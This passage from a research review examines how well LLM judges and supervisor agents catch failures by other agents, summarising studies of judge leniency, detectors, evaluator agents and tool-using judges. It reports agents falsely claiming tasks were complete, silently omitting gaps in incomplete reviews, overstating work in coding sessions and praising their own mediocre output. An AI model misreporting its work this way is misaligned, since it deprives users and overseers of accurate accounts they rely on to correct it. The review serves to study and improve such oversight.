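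Weak and strong judges may use such reasons differently. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges on answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. All the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that got 23.2% of them right. Qwen3-14B accepted half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 81% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more right ones (44%, up from 9%). When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge approved more answers.

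Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, to break up the reasoning. When these came at the start, GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. This shows that coherence matters, but it is weak evidence about whether polish does, because a judge could reasonably distrust an answer about pop music that starts with irrelevant facts about astronomy.

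### Why judges approve too much

Judges may approve wrong work because they can't solve the task themselves. If so, an answer key should help a great deal, and it does. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, difficult exam questions along with the right answers. The judges correctly graded 96.5% of another model's replies. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth for 553 of the 600 replies. The contrast with the feedback study is still large.

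A judge's inability to tell good work from bad doesn't explain why it errs toward approval, though, since it could just as well reject everything. How well a judge tells them apart is separate from how readily it approves. Cai and colleagues measured the ability to tell them apart as d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR), where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Explanations left the average d′ almost unchanged but made judges more likely to approve.

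The same calculation for the feedback study gives a d′ of about 1.1 for both the typical judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore caught more invalid comments by being stricter, apparently without being any better at recognizing them. The low d′ suggests that the task was hard for both, but something else must have made the typical judge so lenient.

Training is a plausible cause of this leniency. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people may reward agreement. This would fit Jain and colleagues' name for the problem, "agreeableness bias", and the effect of the words "correct code". It fits less well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strictness on bare code. Leniency is also easy to change. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, detailed grading instructions lowered the share of errors that were wrong approvals by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy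 hardly changed. None of these studies compared a model before and after training on people's ratings, which would test this explanation directly.

Style explains some wrong approvals, but probably not most. In the image study, judges accepted 58% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and about 70% when they came with one. Without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini was the most lenient judge, accepting 82% of the wrong answers. It had written those answers itself, so it seems more likely to have repeated its own mistakes than to have been swayed by good prose.

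*RealMath-Eval* (2026) also provides evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. It rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misgraded, putting them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them. Style may also have less effect on stronger judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of bias toward padded answers was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the strongest. None of this rules out the familiarity account of self-preference, since text can be predictable to a judge without being polished.

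The judge most likely approves wrong work because it often can't determine whether the work is right, it approves by default, and a relevant explanation makes approval even more likely. Cai and colleagues found that warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model. Hiding the explanation is another option when the answer can stand alone, but a comment on a student's program is itself an explanation. A team can instead test the comment's advice by making the recommended change and running the program again.

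## Believing an agent that says it has finished

An agent usually ends a task with a message about what it did. If the message falsely claims that the task is complete (a "false success"), it can mislead a judge, just as the comment "correct code" did in experiments by Moon and colleagues.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common false successes are and whether judges notice them. The study uses two collections of agent runs, one from simulated customer service and one from simulated personal apps.

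### How often agents report failures as successes

The customer-service runs come from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the benchmark that Im used. Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In each run, an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The benchmark then checks whether the environment ends in the state that a correct run would produce. By this test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

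Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. One set of search patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". Another matched admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained a claim and no admission, and as an honest failure if it contained an admission and no claim. There were 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 were ambiguous because their last messages contained both or neither. A human check of 200 runs labeled as false successes or honest failures agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

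| Domain | Runs | Failures | Share of failures that were false successes | Share of apparent successes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for retail and its table gives 47%. The last column follows from the counts.)

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. This may discourage false claims, but Advani doesn't treat this explanation as proven, since there is only one such domain and it contains only 15 false successes. The search patterns might also miss claims typical of telecom, such as "your data should work now". But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in either of the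 other two domains.

False successes made up 13% of failures by GPT-5.2 but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

The personal-app runs come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all now old. An AppWorld agent can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could label these runs without interpreting any prose. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a reported status, the agent reported success.

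That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two reported success every time they finished, whatever the result, and Advani left them out because their status carried no information. Including them would have raised the share of false successes.

False reports also occur in newer agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review sets of files. They compared the agents' reports with records of what the agents had read. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't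 mention the gap.

Models misreport incomplete work in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it falsely claimed full coverage 59% of the time and disclosed the gap the rest of the time. Grok 4.6 made a false claim only 10% of the time but did not mention the gap 66% of the time. A judge that looks only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

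Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

### What a claim of success is worth

A supervisor agent that receives a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false, which depends on how often agents fail and how they report their failures. The customer-service data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, so about 7% of apparent successes (616 / 8,762) are false.

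This calculation assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success and that none of the ambiguous failures did. If all 361 of them did, the share would be 977 / 9,123, or about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor's agents fail as often as those on the leaderboard, which failed 18% of their runs.

In the app data, the two agent designs that Advani analyzed reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. Their success reports were wrong ten times as often as those in customer service, mainly because the agents failed about three quarters of the runs in which they reported a status.

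The customer-service labels can count a true claim as a false success. The search patterns detect that the agent claimed to have done something, and the benchmark shows that the run failed, but neither establishes that the claim was untrue. For example, an agent that gives a forbidden refund and truthfully reports it counts as a false success, and so does an agent that completes one of two requests and mentions only that one.

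The benchmark can also be wrong about which runs failed. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review one model's runs on 112 retail tasks from tau2-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11 tasks, and in eight the agent had succeeded but the benchmark recorded a failure. In one example, the agent made all the expected changes and correctly told the customer that the remaining flights cost $708, but the benchmark required the number 1628, which included flights the customer was cancelling.

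An error rate of eight in 112 is large when only 22% of Advani's retail runs failed. At that rate, about a third of the retail failures would really be successes. Most of these would probably be labeled false successes, because an agent that has succeeded usually says so. Removing them could lower the false-success share in retail from 47% to about 22%. This is a rough estimate, since the audit covered a different model and its flight example seems to belong to the airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several ways of finding similar errors in the airline tasks of an older version of the benchmark. The AppWorld labels avoid the wording problems, but they also depend on the benchmark's tests.

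### Can judges tell false successes from true ones?

Advani tested five judges on about 300 of the customer-service runs. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani combined the two answers into a score. The judges worked under five different prompts:

- The judge read the whole trajectory.
- It read the trajectory without the agent's last message.
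- It read the whole trajectory and checked five points, such as whether any tool had returned an error.
- It saw the customer's requests and the tool records, but none of the agent's own messages.
- It read the whole trajectory and went through it turn by turn before answering.

Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification along with the whole trajectory. The specification lists the actions that the agent should have taken, which the agent itself never saw. These are the AUROCs for telling false successes from true ones:

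| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

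No result is above 0.65, and many are close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. Even the best judge ranked a false success above a true one in about 36% of pairs.

Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it, because adding the specification didn't improve on Claude Sonnet 4.5's best AUROC of 0.640. But Sonnet got that score without the agent's last message. The fair comparison is with the whole run, where adding the specification raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632. GPT-4o gained 0.041 and Llama didn't improve. With only about 100 runs of each kind, differences this small could be chance. Most of Advani's conclusion still holds for these models, because 0.632 is a poor score for a judge that has a list of the correct actions.

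Newer models have replaced all five judges. The best evidence on newer judges comes from *GAUGE* by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), which also uses the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. Claude Opus 4.8 read each whole run, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored how well the agent had followed the rules and resolved the request. Its AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was 0.73. Of all the runs, 40.2% had failed, compared with 20.0% of the runs that the judge rated highly enough to accept.

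The failures include both false claims of success and runs in which the agent openly admitted that it couldn't help. The admitted failures are easier to spot, so the 0.73 doesn't show that newer judges are better at catching false claims. The 20% also depends on the mix of runs. In a sample where 57% of the runs had failed, 48% of the runs the same judge accepted were failures.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had a judge score conversations as a satisfied or dissatisfied customer might, without seeing the tool calls or the task. Its scores predicted success with an AUROC of 0.49, about chance. Three people who rated how the conversations felt did no better. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The raters weren't trying to detect failure, but their ratings show that a conversation can be pleasant whether or not the agent has done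 what the customer asked.

### Do judges follow confident wording?

Advani argues that judges miss false successes because they treat a confident last message as evidence of success. Advani supports this partly by comparing false successes with honest failures. Every run in both groups failed, so a judge that always recognized failure would give the groups similar scores, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The actual AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that in at least 70% of pairs the judge considered the honest failure more likely to have failed.

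The comparison shows that judges find false successes more convincing, but it doesn't show that the closing words are the reason. An agent that admits failure may also have made fewer changes or transferred the customer to a person, and a judge can see this in the tool records. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the prompts that left out the agent's last message or all of its messages. If the closing words were the whole explanation, the difference should have disappeared with those prompts.

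Removing the last message also helped little in the main test. It raised the AUROC by 0.03 on average across the five judges, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without the message.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the final messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the runs, and each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). Since only the final messages had changed, the rewriting must have caused most of these reversals. This suggests that confident language causes some wrong approvals but is probably not the only cause.

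Advani also reports that judges failed on the app runs, where the agents wrote no closing message. Three judges read only the lists of app calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the best AUROC was 0.54. But all 200 runs were failures, so a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure with equal confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. The result therefore can't show whether judges miss failures in this setting.

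### A classifier that counts words

Advani trained simple classifiers on labeled runs as an alternative to judges. The classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn which ones distinguish false successes from true ones. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The practical test assumes that people can review only a fixed share of all runs, starting with the most suspicious. When they review 10%, they find 72% of the false successes if the classifier ranks the runs and 13% if the best judge does.

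These two figures come from different mixes of runs. When the judge flagged 10% of runs, 58% of its flags were correct, so its correct flags made up 5.8% of all its runs. They caught 13% of the false successes, so false successes made up about 0.058 / 0.13, or 45%, of the judge's test set. The same calculation for the classifier gives 7%, the natural share. Even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of the false successes in the judge's test set by flagging a tenth of the runs.

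The classifier is still far ahead when the judge's results are adjusted to the natural mix. At the same flag rate, the judge would catch about 16% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. Only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct, instead of the published 58%, while half of the classifier's flags are correct.

The 72% is probably too high for new tasks, however. The classifier's published catch rates imply an AUROC of roughly 0.91 or higher, but its AUROC was only 0.83 when all the test tasks were new. It was 0.94 when runs of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data.

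The classifiers do even worse in a new domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the best average AUROC was 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.64 of the best judge, which needed no labeled examples. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83, but the version used in the comparison with the judge got worse. A company would therefore need to label some of its own failures before it could rely on this method.

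The classifier also benefits from how the labels were made. Advani identified false successes by phrases such as "has been", so every false success contains one, whereas a true success can end with any message. The classifier can therefore score well partly by finding these phrases. To check for this, Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the last message lowered it from 0.932 to 0.924. But these checks seem to have used the easier test, where the test tasks also appear in training and a classifier can do well by learning which tasks often fail.

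On the app runs, a classifier that used only the sequence of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new tasks. It separated agents that falsely reported success from those that admitted failure, which anyone can do by reading the status that the agent wrote. The test didn't measure how well the classifier separates false claims of success from true ones, which is what a supervisor needs.

Advani recommends using the classifiers only to choose which runs people should review first, and suggests checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

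### Screens that look finished

Judges of phone-operating agents can make a similar mistake when a screen looks as if the task is complete. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested 30 judges, combining six judging methods with five models, on 931 runs that people had labeled as successes or failures. Their accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash and screenshots from throughout the run. Its published rates imply it approved about 15% of the failed runs.

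The study looked closely at cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong with the same model. The wrong approvals fall into three categories:

- The agent ignored a condition. Asked to find the nearest parking lot, it opened a parking lot on the map, and no judge checked whether another was closer.
- The agent did only part of the task. It typed the right text under the right file name but never saved the note.
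- The screen merely resembled a success. Asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London on a given date, the agent reached a page of matching flights but never identified the cheapest.

In each example, the screen contains real evidence of progress. The judge's mistake is to accept it as evidence for the whole task.

How often this happened depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, 71 of the 78 shared errors were wrong approvals. Of these, 27 involved ignored conditions, 27 partial completions and 17 misleading screens. With GPT-5 mini, only 18 of 48 were wrong approvals. It more often rejected good work, for example because the agent had completed the task earlier and then moved to a different screen.

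The method also affected whether a judge tended to believe that an agent had finished. One method gave the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked on it. Used with Qwen, it approved 98% of the successful runs but also about 40% of the failed ones. Another, which had GPT-5 mini check a list of sub-goals, approved only about 6% of the failed runs but rejected more than a third of the successful ones.

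### Reports from real coding sessions

The studies above use benchmark tasks, where each run either passes or fails. In real software work, an agent can do much of what it was asked and still claim to have done more than it did.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had described its own work inaccurately. The episodes became less common over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. These figures exclude any false report that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

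*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents get wrong when they report on their work. Its data come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 85% of the sessions in the first release and 69% in a later one, so the results may apply less well to other agents.

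The researchers began with 1,221 of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had found. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake, and compared each claim with the record of the agent's work. For 339 claims, the record was good enough to show what had gone wrong:

| Problem with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work had achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
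| Misreported an action, a number or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| Gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| Credited work or information to the wrong source, item or version | 28 | 8.3% |

(Some claims have more than one problem.)

In 110 of the overstated claims, the agent described work as complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong. In another 71, it promised behavior that failed under some condition the promise covered. In 56, it had made a real change or passed a real check but treated that as proof of more than it showed.

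One agent had to update a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the agent's push didn't update it. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. The health check showed an earlier commit (a saved version of the code), and the new build hadn't started.

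A judge that checked only whether the tests had passed or the service was running would have approved both reports. To find the errors, it would have had to notice where the agent pushed the code and which version the health check tested. Both facts were in the records, so in these cases the judge wouldn't have needed to trust the agent's account.

These examples come from mistakes that users caught, so they can't show how common such claims are. To measure that, Yang, He and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. A report on successful work can contain a wrong number, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed. The developers worked in public repositories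 and had chosen to share their sessions, so the rate of false or unsupported claims may be different inside companies.

When users challenged a mistaken report, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. Part of the agent's time went into finishing or repairing the work.

The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the records that precede it. It picks out the claims that the records can confirm or contradict, and looks for the kinds of problem found in the earlier cases. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

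| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognizing faithful ones. The test covered 2,356 claims, of which about 480 were unfaithful, judging by the published rates. FaithDetector missed about 60 of the unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms, whereas the simple request missed about 190 and raised nearly 80 false alarms.

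Both methods did far better than Advani's judges, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell why. GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model, and it judged individual claims instead of whole tasks. Comparing the two prompts is more informative, because the model and the evidence are the same. The comparison suggests that a judge with the records it needs can still miss many false claims unless it checks each claim in the report against those records. The experiment can't separate the effect of checking each claim from the effect of knowing the common kinds of error.

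FaithDetector may also miss more than the table suggests, because the test included only claims that the researchers had extracted and could settle from the records. They note that estimating how much it misses would require checking the full reports, not just those claims.

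## A separate evaluator agent, and what it is allowed to see

FaithDetector checks an agent's claims against the record of its run. When the agent has built something, a judge can also test the product by using it. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a system that builds web applications from a short request and has a separate agent test them.

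### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

The system has three agents, all running on Claude. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out fine technical detail, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The builder then writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator tests the result of each sprint and passes or fails it.

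Rajasekaran used separate agents for building and judging because agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong. A separate evaluator still tended to be lenient toward work by a language model, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

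Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the running application's features as a user would. It also tests the server and the database, then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the builder gets a list of faults to fix.

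One criterion was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The code contained a function for filling the rectangle, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it properly. A reviewer who only checked that the function existed would have missed the fault.

At first, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds its grading was reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. The post doesn't report how much sound work the stricter evaluator rejected.

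### What the system cost and produced

*Harness design for long-running application development* reports the time and cost of three runs:

| Run | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full system | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified system | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The single agent's game maker looked acceptable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, although the player's character overlapped a platform after landing on it and one wall was too high to jump.

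Rajasekaran used Claude Opus 4.5 for the game makers, then switched to Opus 4.6 for the music program and dropped the sprints, so the evaluator tested only complete versions. In the first round, it reported that several central features were only for show. For example, users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

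The three rounds of testing cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, and the two rounds of repairs they led to cost another $42.77. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the builder already handled reliably, though it still helped with harder ones. Newer models have since replaced both versions.

This is a developer's account of its own system, with no controlled comparison. The two game makers came from one run each, and the full system also had a planner, a 16-feature specification and 22 times the budget, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The evaluator was a separate agent that also tried out the application, so the effect of using a different judge can't be separated from the effect of better evidence.

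Khullar and colleagues tested the first change alone by moving a patch into a fresh context. The same model then became better at telling its good patches from its bad ones. Other experiments keep the judge the same and change what it sees.

### The same judge with more evidence

Mohammadi's refund desk, described earlier, is well suited to this because every faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one planted fault. This makes it possible to calculate a judge's paired discrimination:

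paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

The judge that saw only the request and reply scored zero on the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, because it flagged the clean originals just as often as the faulty versions. Its apparent detection rates of 34% to 76% reflect which requests it tended to flag. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly passed an ineligible request to a person. Fault types that can occur only in refunds therefore seemed easier to catch.

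When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults. The apparent detection rate fell by up to 54 points, even though the judge could not detect these faults in either test.

A judge can get a positive paired discrimination score when faults are visible in the reply. The same judge flagged 34% of the originals in both of the following comparisons. It flagged every run in which the agent had stopped too early, for a score of 0.66, and half of the runs with an invented promise in the reply, for a score of 0.16.

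The judge that saw every step had different instructions as well as more evidence. To separate the two, Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the same model. These are the scores for the faults that left the reply unchanged:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped when the evidence was missing. When every step was visible, even the judge asked only about the reply caught all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. When told to check each step, the judge caught the rest of those runs too.

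The judge still often missed promises that the agent had invented. In one reply, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It had the evidence against these promises but didn't compare the reply with it.

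The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than an agent's own. Mohammadi had the same model handle 60 cases, and a rule-based check found that 13 had failed, all because the agent stopped too early. When told to check each step, the judge flagged 6 of the 13 failures and 4 of the 47 other cases. When shown only the request and reply, it flagged 11 of the failures but also 18 of the other cases. In the seven failures that the step-by-step judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the case. The sample is small, and the model was judging its own work, but false successes like these are what a supervisor most needs to catch.

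*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) varied the evidence on a larger scale. Seven judge models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, assessed existing agent runs from four benchmarks, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden. Replacing a stretch of work with only the result it returned made 30.9% of the previously correct verdicts wrong or unusable.

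Restoring hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts across three ways of hiding it. Some of that recovery is chance, since asking again without new evidence recovered 23% to 33% in a smaller test with two of the models. In that test, restoring only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the evidence itself, and the names alone were a poor substitute for the details and results.

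Instructions affected how the judges failed. When the researchers merged several operations into one and hid the details, judges asked directly for a verdict got 15.8% of their previously correct verdicts wrong and left 0.7% undecided. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient got 10.6% wrong and left 24.0% undecided. An undecided case takes extra time to resolve, but it is safer than a wrong approval. The study followed only verdicts that were initially correct, so it doesn't measure the net effect of hiding evidence.

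### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge that can look at the files or the database doesn't have to rely on the record it receives. In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues replayed each agent's actions to recreate the files, database or office document it had left behind, then let the judge examine the result. For web research, the judge could open pages and check the agent's sources. The tools raised the judges' F1, as mentioned earlier, but their effect on wrong approvals was uneven:

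| Judge and task | Bad work approved without tools | Bad work approved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, spreadsheets | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, databases | 46% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, databases | 70% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, files | 50% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, in-depth web research | 21% | 36% |

In web research, giving DeepSeek tools raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.82 because it approved 83% of the good work instead of 51%. It also approved more bad work, so the tools made it worse at blocking bad research.

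F1 can also make a weak judge look competent. The published rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that approved all of them would have an F1 of 0.62. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek both scored 0.60 without tools, and 0.68 and 0.73 respectively with them, so on these tasks they did better than automatic approval only when they had access to the files.

Giving a judge tools often helped more than choosing a stronger model. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the larger GPT-5 without them. DeepSeek with tools scored 0.77, higher than any of the 13 models tested without tools, the best of which was Gemini 3 Pro at 0.75.

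The remaining errors mostly came from how the judge used the evidence. In Shi and colleagues' breakdown of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts on file tasks, the model misread a tool's output in about 56% of cases, drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence in another 37%, and failed to use the right tool in only about 7%.

In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found these copies and considered the correct reading of the task, but called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the run. Anthropic's evaluator made the same kind of mistake before its instructions changed. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since DeepSeek's overall score was the same with its reasoning mode on or off.

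A program can sometimes replace the judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checks with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. Programs that read the exact state of the application agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a language model judge agreed on 95. The judge worked from the record of the run and often had to infer what was not visible on the screen, such as earlier output in a terminal window. However, someone has to write a checking program for each kind of task, and the program needs access to the application's data.

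A judge's evidence should also differ from the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads something the agent didn't use. If an agent and its judge both rely on the same outdated document, they can agree on a wrong answer even if they use different models.

### Results that are not in the files

Sometimes the evidence isn't in the work at all. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a web page to attract more signups. A simulator calculated the number of signups from four features: whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each cycle it proposed a change, and one of three methods decided whether to keep it:

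- The first accepted the agent's own report that the change was an improvement.
- The second used a stronger model as the judge, which read all the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and reject by default.
- The third kept a change only if the simulator showed more signups.

Each method ran three times for six cycles, or 18 cycles in all. The page started at 33.3 signups on average.

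| Method | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final signups |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 44% | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its reports could not show which cycles had actually produced one. The zero in the last row is by definition, because that method accepts a change only if signups rise.

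The judge's published rates correspond to accepting 4 of 10 changes that didn't help and 5 of 8 that did, so it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. With so few cases, it can't be distinguished from a judge that accepts half of all changes at random. Its mistakes were reasonable. For instance, it accepted a redesigned page header and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but the larger page reduced signups by 23.

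Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success was visible in the files, with requirements such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted no useless changes. Half of the changes accepted on the basis of the agent's own reports still achieved nothing.

The 44% is specific to this setup, because the researchers chose how the simulator responds to each feature and no judge could have known their choices. But real designers often don't know how users will respond either, which is why companies test changes on actual users instead of relying on expert opinion. It is fairly safe to conclude that when success depends on how people respond, reading the work more carefully can't replace measuring the response.

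The study was motivated by a real web service that ran an agent loop for about six weeks. The loop judged its own progress by whether it had produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups and payments were zero or flat. After the operators added a check on these outcomes, the agent began to release changes instead of writing more analysis. This single case had no control, so it can't establish that the check caused the shift.

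### Quality without a test

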